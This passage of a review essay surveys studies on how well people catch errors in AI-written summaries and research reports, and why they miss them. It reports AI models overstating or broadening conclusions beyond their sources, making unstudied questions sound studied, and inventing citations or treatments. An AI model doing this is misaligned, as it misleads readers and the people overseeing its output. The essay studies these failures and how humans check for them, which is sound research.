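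The obvious objection is that the AI judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence, the summary's lowest score drops to 0 but its mean barely changes. DiverSumm's summaries average about 8.5 sentences, so a judge that wrongly flagged 10% of correct sentences would flag at least one sentence in about 59% of flawless summaries. Zhang and colleagues calculated how unreliable a judge would have to be to undermine their test, and all five judges were more reliable than that. However, they estimated the judges' error rates from only 100 summaries, and even Qwen3-32B misjudged 10% to 14% of the sentences.

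The results also don't show that people knowingly forgive errors. Someone who rejects every summary in which they notice an error, but who notices each wrong sentence only half the time, will reject 50% of summaries with one wrong sentence and about 88% of those with three. Their verdicts will look as if they averaged the accuracy of the sentences, even though they never knowingly accepted an error.

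### Does it help to judge smaller pieces?

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries. Three people rated each summary as a whole, and three people judged each clause. With clause-by-clause judging, the typical spread between people's scores on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles.

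Part of this gain occurs because the clause-by-clause score is an average. If two people disagree about one clause out of 20, their scores differ by only five points. But if that clause contains the summary's only error, they disagree about whether the summary is faithful.

The researchers also found that checking a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as checking all of them (a correlation of 0.89). This shortcut is useful for comparing models but much less useful for someone relying on a particular summary. If they checked only half the clauses, they would have a 50% chance of skipping the one with the error.

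People agree less when they judge summaries of long and specialized texts, even one sentence at a time. For *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), three people judged each of 8,133 summary sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.63 and 0.78 for short texts such as news articles and everyday conversations. It was between 0.42 and 0.49 for government reports, medical papers, science fiction and interviews. Long meetings were an exception, at 0.65. Software highlighted the parts of the source most similar to each summary sentence and showed all three annotators the same AI verdict, so they may have agreed partly because they followed it.

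### Errors that careful readers miss

People can also agree with each other and all be wrong. For *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), the researchers collected 96 AI summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit, most of them less than a page long. They looked for errors in three ways:

- **Sentence by sentence.** Three freelancers judged every sentence. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
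- **Discussion.** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they reached the same verdict.
- **AI suggestions.** GPT-4 listed possible errors. Three other freelancers decided whether each one was real, then judged the whole summary.

After merging the results and removing false alarms from the third method, the researchers concluded that 60 of the 96 summaries contained an error.

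| Method | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | Faithful summaries rejected (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Discussion | 43 | 0 |
| AI suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The zeros are true by definition because the researchers counted every error from the first two methods as real. The figures are calculated from the percentages they reported.

High agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they found all the errors. The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence had an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, but they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The researchers at first all gave the same verdict on only 46% of the summaries, but after discussion they missed only 17 of the unfaithful ones.

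Subbiah and colleagues call an unfaithful summary easy if all three methods caught it and hard if at least one missed it. Only 20 of the 60 were easy. Their errors tended to concern the main events. In one summary, a boy wakes up in the hospital and agrees to go to rehab, but in the story he keeps quiet. Errors in the hard summaries were often small details or slight changes of meaning. In one of these, a man turns the main character down and calls her a Karen, but in the story it is his husband who calls her that. Only the freelancers with AI suggestions caught that error.

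Each method caught unfaithful summaries that the other two missed. The sentence-by-sentence check caught two, the discussion four and the AI suggestions six. But freelancers also rejected correct summaries because of the suggestions. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father through the narrator, who suffers for it. GPT-4 wrongly flagged a summary for calling the narrator a victim of the curse, and the freelancers accepted the suggestion.

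The choice of annotators mattered even more. In an early comparison, four workers from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork, a website for freelancers, judged the summaries. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers in a group accepted it. The Mechanical Turk group passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork group 64%, and the researchers 45%. The Mechanical Turk group rejected about three summaries, although 60 contained errors.

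The models that were newer at the time (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) seemed to make subtler errors. In the sentence-by-sentence check, all three freelancers spotted the same error in nine of the 15 unfaithful summaries by older models, but in only five of the 20 by newer ones. These numbers are small, but Subbiah and colleagues expected the trend to continue.

### What it takes to check a summary of a book

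Books take hours to read, compared with a few minutes for a Reddit story. To save reading time, *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used 14 paid annotators who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 of these books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The annotators judged each claim, gave reasons and looked for quotes from the book as evidence.

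Even so, the work cost $5,200, or $40 per summary. An annotator took about 11 hours to check the five summaries of one book, or more than five minutes per claim.

The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had 91% of its claims rated faithful, and the other models had between 69% and 78%. But the summaries averaged about 24 claims each, and only five of the 130 had every claim rated faithful.

Of 205 unfaithful claims the researchers analyzed, the annotators could refute 36.8% directly from the text. Another 50.2% required indirect reasoning. The rest were matters of opinion or needed information from outside the book. One annotator rejected a summary's claim that a character admired a rival writer, because no part of the book shows this admiration.

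Annotators also had trouble finding evidence for true claims. One was sure that a novel dealt with "the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a quote that proved it. Another wrote that for claims about writing style, an accurate citation would be the whole book. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) also reports that finding evidence took annotators more time than any other part of checking.

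Kim and colleagues treated the annotators' verdicts as correct, so their study shows how much effort the checking took but not how many errors the annotators missed.

### Marking the exact words

Writers can use marked phrases to see what to fix, but people seldom mark the same phrases. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied one-line hotel highlights that a model had written from longer descriptions in *Real-World Summarization*. They recruited 124 people through Prolific to mark any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check, and two people examined each highlight.

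The researchers measured agreement with F1, which is 1 if two people mark all the same passages and 0 if they have none in common. F1 was between 0.28 and 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.20 when a match also required the same type of error.

The annotators mostly marked too much. Company experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect people marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the text. People at CSIRO who saw only three paragraphs may have rejected correct answers for a similar reason.

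Careless work accounts for some of the disagreement. Only 24% of the annotators passed the hidden attention checks, one of which was a highlight that mentioned views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing. They concluded that online crowds are not suited to judging long texts when the judgments may be subjective.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* handles disagreement differently, by letting the two people who judge each sentence mark it as ambiguous. This separates disagreements over sentences that reasonable people could read either way from those caused by annotators' mistakes.

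### What a summary leaves out

To find a fact that a summary leaves out, a person has to decide what matters in the source and then look for it in the summary. Lee and colleagues measured completeness this way. They prepared a list of key facts for each text, had people confirm that the facts were important and correct, and calculated the share that a reader could find in or infer from the summary.

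Deciding which omissions matter is the hard part, because every summary leaves out most of its source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked two AI models to grade the importance of details in medical consultations. Without written criteria, the models agreed barely more than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given criteria, reached 0.66.

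Readers who know a text well notice omissions. In *FABLES*, annotators complained of missing information in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 81% of those by GPT-4 Turbo. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out key events. Similarly, ten physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records, and they reported missing information more often than invented information.

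Such comments don't show how many omissions people overlook. The best evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Fox and colleagues add that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of harmful omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. These rates may not apply to summaries, since the experiment tested replies to patients.

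AI judges, by contrast, were much worse at finding omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of medical notes, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They had a GPT model, set up in eight ways, rate the flawed and clean notes separately. The model rated the flawed note lower than the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The model had to answer without extended reasoning, which may have lowered its accuracy, but a Gemini model showed the same gap.

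The model caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. This approach helped little when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading. Such repetition is common in medical notes, and about a third of the facts in the test appeared more than once.

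### Conclusions broader than the source

A summary can also drop the limits on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three changes:

| Change | In the original | In the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a general rule | Hip and knee surgery patients with osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin prevents clots better than aspirin after such surgery |
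| From past to present | Coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
| From a finding to advice | The results support the Mediterranean diet for certain patients | Doctors should consider it as the preferred diet for heart patients |

In another example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option." Someone checking that sentence would find the drug, the patients and the improvement in the source, but could easily overlook the missing 26-week limit or the added claim about safety.

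Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. So did 40 of the summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by Llama 3.3. When the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the figure rose to 87 for DeepSeek, 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 93 for Llama 3.3. They didn't try this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24.

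Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by experts for a medical journal's news service. They write that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which exaggerates the difference when read that way. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the same odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice as many.

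The definition is also strict. Many readers would accept the present tense in the coffee example, and the researchers didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Turning a finding into a general rule is more serious. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that a general statement can mislead even when the finding is solid, because it hides differences between individuals and situations.

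Those models are now old, but newer ones still overstate. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. They define "smoothing" as drawing conclusions stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. One AI agent searched the documents for support and another for limits and counterevidence. An AI judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading.

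| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| QUEST | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Some of these conclusions overstated true findings. Others combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report claimed that combining three techniques for speeding up AI models would keep a very large model fast. The sources supported each technique in certain settings, but none had tested all three at once.

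The percentages are probably less reliable than the ranking. Two people who scored 73 of the conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. One of them agreed with the AI judge on only 62% of the conclusions it had scored 3 or more. People therefore find it hard to say exactly how far a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, even when they are looking for this problem.

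One cause may be that the agents read little of what they cited. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying mostly on search snippets. When the researchers gave them the full documents and told them to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either step alone helped much less.

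A model's answer may also mislead readers about something the model can judge correctly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged that 98% of the questions were unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It and other models made the questions sound partly studied by overstating what related papers had shown. A reader who opened those papers would find real work on the topic and would have to read closely to see that it didn't answer the question.

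## Do experts do better?

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists, who may already know the papers behind an answer, see at once what other readers find only by reading closely. Specialists checked deep research reports on questions from their own fields and, without help, judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

### Reports on the experts' own questions

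The experts were PhD students who had published and reviewed papers in the area they checked. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Huang and colleagues wanted current students because, in trial runs, professors and other senior researchers often paid less attention to fine details, despite their broader knowledge.

Each expert wrote six narrow research questions, and three AI systems wrote reports on them. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most sure about, one from each system. The test used 15 reports, which suggests five experts, though the researchers don't give the number.

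A report could contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled about 40 from each, favoring those that mattered to the report's argument and those that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was a whole sentence, which the expert marked as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A sentence failed if any part of it was unsupported. The experts judged each sentence against published research in general, so they tested whether it was true as far as the literature shows, not only whether it matched the cited source.

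Among the 621 sentences, the researchers hid 143 whose correct verdict they already knew. Of these, 23 were true and narrow enough for the researchers to confirm from the cited source. The other 120 were real sentences they had altered to make them false. They had planned four false claims for each true one but ended up with about five. The experts knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to get full pay.

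### Errors in collecting, analyzing and generalizing

Huang and colleagues based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen in real reports. They sorted these by the stage of research at which each one arises:

| Stage | Original claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Guo and colleagues highlight how mobile pieces of DNA spread antibiotic resistance in soil, and Forsberg and colleagues note that other resistance genes move less | The same findings, with the two papers swapped |
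| Analyzing | Soil affected by people has about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | It has one per 300 cells |
| Generalizing | Among 245 Duolingo learners, grit was one of the factors linked to better listening scores, and motivation and age also played roles | Grit was the main factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

Errors in collecting information also include inventing references and ignoring counterevidence. Errors in analyzing it include reversing cause and effect and blending the results of separate studies, and errors in generalizing from it include dropping the conditions on a finding.

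A reader could check each of these examples against just one or two papers. But even someone who knows the subject may not suspect an error. The science in the sentence with the swapped names is correct, so an environmental engineer would find nothing odd in it. Only someone who remembers the two papers or opens them can tell that the names are the wrong way around.

### What a score of 60.8% means

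The experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly. A checker who rejected every claim would have judged 120 correctly, or 83.9%, if "contradicted" and "inconclusive" both count as rejections, as they do when Huang and colleagues score automatic checkers.

Rejecting every claim would still be a bad way to check a report. Excluding the altered sentences, the experts eventually judged 27% of the claims unsupported, so rejecting them all would have been wrong for the other 73%. The hidden test was the reverse of the situation at CSIRO, where most answers were right.

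The score also leaves the error detection rate uncertain. If the experts recognized all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected every true claim, they caught 87, or 73%. The rate was probably nearer 53%, because the true claims were narrow and had citations, which should have made them easy to confirm. Members of the public at CSIRO caught about 74% of errors with the full article, but they worked with a single short text, and the errors were cruder.

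The experts reported high confidence in their verdicts. About a month after the experiment, they were shown how the researchers had made the hidden claims, and they agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts, so a faulty answer key can't explain their mistakes.

Haste does not obviously explain these results. The whole project took over 400 hours for 944 claims, an average of at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of checking. Those claims include 323 about computer science that the researchers' own team checked. In the trial runs, a hard claim could take hours, and people's attention faded over long sessions. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was also slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, although both topics concern language models.

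The experts did use their knowledge to catch some of the real errors. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for scheduling projects when conditions keep changing. An expert marked this inconclusive because recent reviews call the method promising but offer few direct comparisons with other methods. No single passage refutes the claim, and a reader outside the field might not know which reviews to consult.

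### Judging a dispute instead of a claim

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims. Where it disagreed with the recorded verdict, it gave its own, with reasons and evidence. The expert compared the two cases and was to change the recorded verdict only if the AI's case was stronger. The researchers repeated this with two more agents, each better than the last. They did not tell the experts how good the agents were, and warned them that both the AI's verdicts and their own included mistakes.

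| Round | AI agent | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | Basic agent with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | Specialized agent with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | Specialized agent with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The experts needed two audits to beat the 83.9% that a checker could score by rejecting every claim. But auditing was faster for them than checking from scratch. A claim took a little over half as long in the first audit and about 30% as long in the other two.

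The first audit shows how the experts used the AI's arguments. These counts are calculated from the researchers' percentages:

| Before the first audit | Hidden claims | Expert right afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The AI was right about 104 of the claims, or 73%. If the experts had always accepted its answer, their accuracy would have risen by 12 percentage points. It rose by almost 20 because they usually rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong. The experts and the AI disagreed on 63 claims, and the experts' final answer was right on 51 of them, or 81%.

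This suggests that judging a dispute is easier than checking a claim from scratch. When the AI disputes a false sentence that an expert has accepted, the expert gets a specific reason to doubt it and evidence they might not have found. The *DeepFact* experts had already formed their own view when the AI argued against it. At CSIRO, by contrast, AI explanations written to justify the answers led people to miss more errors.

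### What else could explain the improvement?

The experts saw the disputed claims more than once, and a second look might have helped even without an AI. The experiment had no group that rechecked claims unaided, so we can't tell how much. The method sends experts only the verdicts that the AI disputes, so they would have had little reason to return to the 16 claims that both the expert and the AI had got wrong. The fact that nobody corrected any of those claims is therefore weak evidence that a second look alone doesn't help.

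Growing suspicion is another possible explanation. About 84% of the hidden claims were false. If the same share of the disputed claims were false, an expert who always sided with the more critical verdict would have been right about 84% of the time, slightly more often than the real experts were. But suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the experts ended up accepting most of the claims that the researchers had not altered.

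The later gains are harder to credit to the experts because the agents also improved, and even someone who just agreed with the agent would score higher with a better one. Accuracy rose by about five points between the second and third audits (plausible range 1.4 to 7.9). By then the experts also knew the reports and the literature better, which may be why they worked faster.

It is also unclear whether the AI helped more by arguing or by finding evidence. When AI agents audited each other, a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditor's skill did. If the same is true of people, a list of relevant passages might have helped the experts nearly as much as the AI's arguments did.

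### What researchers check in their own work

The *DeepFact* experts had to give a verdict on every claim they received, whereas researchers at work decide what to check and often decide not to check. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics (11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers) use chatbots for a research task they had already planned. The participants described their thoughts aloud for half an hour. To avoid influencing them, the team at City St George's, University of London, did not tell them beforehand that the study was about how people check answers.

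Four of the participants asked for a summary of a paper. Those who already knew the paper checked particular points, often because something clashed with what they remembered. When the paper was new to participants, they often accepted the summary without checking it, partly because they thought chatbots were good at summarizing. So people checked less when they were also less able to notice a mistake from memory.

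Knowing the subject made some people suspicious when a chatbot credited a claim to the wrong source, but others accepted an answer because they recognized the authors and ideas it mentioned. One person with no background in a topic said they accepted an answer if it sounded plausible.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. That is reasonable if they do check then, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that that time may never come. Six also noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, but decided that it "kind of doesn't matter." The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because they wanted to know that.

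Participants often checked a claim by opening the source and searching for the chatbot's words. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then dropped "theory" and found the passage. Others failed because the chatbot had reworded the idea or because they couldn't remember the chatbot's exact phrase. Rewording also slowed people down in the Stanford experiment.

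People could spot some errors by their form. One person, for example, noticed that a chatbot had merged two list items and went back to the source. Relevance was harder to judge, because answers often began by restating the question and listed papers with fitting titles. People discovered that a paper didn't address their question only after opening it. Even then they could be misled. One person discarded a paper because an AI tool had wrongly labeled it a systematic review.

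The study did not count the errors in the answers or how many of them participants caught. It also missed decisions that participants made without saying anything, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues think that most quick decisions not to check were made silently.

Researchers who are more open about distrusting AI still have trouble checking how it combines their sources. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers in computer science, biology, English and political science about using AI for literature reviews. The interviewees compared its output with original PDFs, looked up papers' permanent identifiers and copied titles into Google Scholar. Finding a title in Google Scholar takes seconds and shows that the paper exists, but it doesn't show whether the AI has described the paper correctly or placed it properly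 among other work.

The interviewees worried that a chatbot would change the meaning of their text while revising it. It could move a citation from the idea it supported to an unrelated one, or weaken technical distinctions. Searching for the cited titles would not reveal either change, since every paper would still be real. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," one interviewee said. Most therefore used AI to find and organize papers, and rarely let it write a review on its own.

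### What clinicians catch

Doctors have a strong reason to check AI drafts, because they sign them and patients may be harmed by a mistake. Yet in the 2025 experiment with planted errors in replies to patients, physicians missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts. Fox and colleagues list results from other medical studies that help to put this in context:

| Checkers | What they had to find | Result |
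|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with the source beside them | Omissions | 50.4% found |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that a reader could notice without another source | 61.8% found on average |
| Two physicians | Notes with altered or invented content | 81% and 69% of notes judged correctly |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and the two physicians' figures measure accuracy, not error detection. But even specialists with the evidence in front of them missed about half of the omissions. The radiologists' individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so people in the same profession doing the same kind of task can differ widely as checkers.

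Errors visible in the text appear easier to fix. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong in its sentence. But omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the paper.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an unplanned error from a trial in an emergency department. In an audit of 50 AI drafts, one described a splint and dressing nobody had applied. Six physicians each edited this draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. This is consistent with experience helping, but a single error and six physicians are very weak evidence.

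The same audit found six omissions in the drafts. When physicians wrote up those cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of the 36 notes. Many doctors may therefore consider an omission unimportant even if an auditor counts it as an error.

Experts also disagree about what deserves correction. In another study that Fox and colleagues describe, ten clinicians judged whether an AI checker's warnings pointed to real problems. Their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a comparison across five countries, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. These percentages alone don't show whether the clinicians missed many errors or the software flagged trivial ones.

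### What lawyers catch

Expertise doesn't help if experts don't use it, and in law some fail to make even an easy check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings that contained invented citations, and the number is growing each year. Some people who use AI to draft filings have no legal training, but others are attorneys, who know how to look up a case.

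Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defense under certain conditions. The case exists, but a lawyer who reads it finds no such ruling in it.

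*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a stronger argument about what AI drafts leave out, such as a binding precedent or an important fact. It argues that nothing in a draft points to what is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That seems right for a lawyer new to the area of law, but a lawyer who already knows the binding case could notice its absence without repeating the research. In the article's own example, a New York judge complained that AI-generated filings ignored precedents from a higher court.

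An experiment on court paperwork suggests that AI can help people check documents when the questions are specific. A court may enter a default judgment when the person sued doesn't respond, but reviewers must first confirm that the filing meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant with citations raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, or 6% in relative terms. Those figures imply a rise from about 88% to 94%, which would remove nearly half of the mistakes. The assistant also cut review time by 24% to 34%.

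Mistakes fell most, by 62%, on the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt. They also fell a lot on the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. These are mostly simple answers, so the result may not apply to a summary of a long case. The reviewers were also checking filings with an AI's help, not looking for errors in an AI's draft.

### Which kind of expertise helps?

Someone might check well because they know the subject, know the source text or are skilled at checking. None of these studies compares the three directly, but the evidence is strongest for knowing the source text. People who had read a novel could judge nearly all the claims about it, although those claims were not designed to fool experts. The academics at City checked summaries mainly when they already knew the paper. In *DeepFact*, an expert needed to know two particular papers to catch the swapped names.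 But even researchers who had just read a short story missed errors in summaries of it.

Knowing the subject helps a reader judge claims that no single source can settle, such as whether a method is the most promising in its field, and notice when something important is missing. But the useful knowledge seems to be narrow. In the *DeepFact* trial runs, experts made mistakes even when the claims came from a neighboring specialty. A familiar idea or author can also make a wrong answer look right.

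Skill at checking is the hardest to judge from this evidence. The radiologists' wide range suggests this skill varies a lot among people with similar training, though part of the range could be due to chance. One of the academics at City checked sources for research ideas more strictly than two others, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues connect this with the person's past work as a journalist. The *DeepFact* experts were much better at weighing an AI's challenge than at finding errors unaided, so someone who is poor at one part of checking may be good at another.

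People usually ask for a deep research report because they haven't read the sources, so they are likely to lack the knowledge that seems to help most in checking it.

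## Why do people accept errors they could have found?

The *DeepFact* experts could search the literature and took their time, yet they accepted many claims that they later agreed were false. Some may have read the evidence without noticing the problem. Others may have decided that checking further wasn't worth the effort, or found the claim so convincing that they didn't doubt it. The difference matters because paying people to check more carefully won't help much if they overlook problems in what they read. People also sometimes notice an error and accept the answer anyway, but the research on averaging bias shows that this is hard to distinguish from not noticing it.

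### Readers miss contradictions they are looking for

*The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982) describes an experiment in which 94 students each read three short texts, about the Black Death, inflation and media politics. Two of the three ended with a sentence that contradicted the one before it. The researchers told the students to look for contradictions, went through two examples with them, and gave them unlimited time. The students wrote down the numbers of any conflicting sentences and rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4.

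Half of the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The wording of the contradictions also varied. According to the second-to-last sentence of the text about media politics, voters often change which party and candidate they prefer. In one version, the last sentence attributes "this stability" in their opinions to confusion among voters, as if the text had already said that their opinions were stable. In the other, the last sentence is a short argument that the confusion stabilizes opinions.

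| How the contradiction was worded | Caught in one paragraph | Caught in three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| As something already mentioned | 89% | 64% |
| As new information | 68% | 38% |

These rates are calculated from the researchers' counts. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back for what it refers to, and so notice the conflict. But readers add new information to what they have already understood without comparing the two. Most of an AI answer is new to the person who asked for it, so they may read it less carefully.

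The conflicting sentences were always next to each other, so the distance between them can't explain the lower detection rates in the longer texts. According to the researchers, a longer text gives readers more ideas to connect a new sentence to, which makes them less likely to connect it to the one it contradicts. When the last two sentences were consistent, students with longer texts wrongly flagged them slightly more often than the other students did (19% against 15%), so they weren't simply more reluctant to report a problem. Other experiments have found that distance does affect how readers respond to an inconsistency. But it made no clear difference when readers also had to remember something else, which weakened their response at any distance.

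Two earlier trials by the same researchers are closer to the problem of checking a synthesized answer. Students read 1,600 words about how people perceive the size of objects. A sentence near the end contradicted a conclusion that the earlier text implied but never stated. In the first trial, 92% of the students were fairly or very certain that they understood the contradictory passage. In the second, 95% were confident, and nobody interviewed afterward reported noticing the contradiction. Many of these students had been unsure about the earlier passages, so some probably couldn't have noticed the contradiction, but they were still confident that they understood the last passage.

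Confidence was also a poor guide in the main experiment. Students gave their understanding one of the top two ratings in 80% of the cases where they caught the contradiction and 68% of those where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar term. An overlooked contradiction gives them no such warning. This could explain why people at CSIRO were about equally confident in all three groups, even though those with AI explanations missed far more errors.

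Readers can miss an inconsistency even when they remember the fact that would reveal it. In an experiment reported in *Text validation* (2023), people judged whether sentences were consistent with a text and missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into questions, people answered those about the inconsistent details as accurately as the others, so they had taken in the information but hadn't used it to judge the statements.

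Readers may also forget a detail because it conflicts with what they believe a text is about. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many didn't notice the contradictions. Those who missed them often later remembered only one of the statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch reproduced this pattern with a model of reading in which people give more weight to statements that seem important. Giving these statements more weight is normal and useful, but readers who trust their overall interpretation too much can forget a statement that contradicts it.

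A summary gives people an overall interpretation before they open the source. Someone who has just read that feeding predators saved the capercaillie's nests may treat a result that complicates this as a minor detail. None of these experiments tested this effect, because each contradiction was within a single text. It helps that a person comparing an AI answer with a source knows which claim they are checking. But the conflicting evidence may be many pages away, and often no single sentence contradicts the answer.

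### When checking costs more than it seems worth

People often don't look at the evidence, so overlooking a conflict in it can't explain all the errors they accept. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that this is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort and benefit of working on a problem against those of accepting the AI's answer.

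The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People's over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they could see the AI's route. Checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is much less work than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the route made little difference, since people could find the exit themselves.

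For someone who cares only about time, the choice can be written as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile if:

q × d × L > c

Here *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the time an accepted error would waste, and *c* is the time the check takes.

Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and accepting an error wastes an hour. Checking a simple answer with one claim might take 15 seconds and have a 95% chance of catching an error. The check would save 0.02 × 0.95 × 60 = 1.14 minutes on average, over four times as long as it takes. Checking a synthesized answer with 20 claims might take 10 minutes and have a 50% chance of catching an error. If errors are independent, the answer has about a 33% chance of containing at least one, so the check would save about 10 minutes on average, which is no more than it takes.

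The result depends heavily on what the user believes about *q*. Someone who thinks the synthesized answer is as reliable as the simple one would expect the check to save 36 seconds and wouldn't bother. The time needed for checking is therefore only part of the problem. Users may also not realize that a long answer is more likely to contain an error, which is a reason to check it more.

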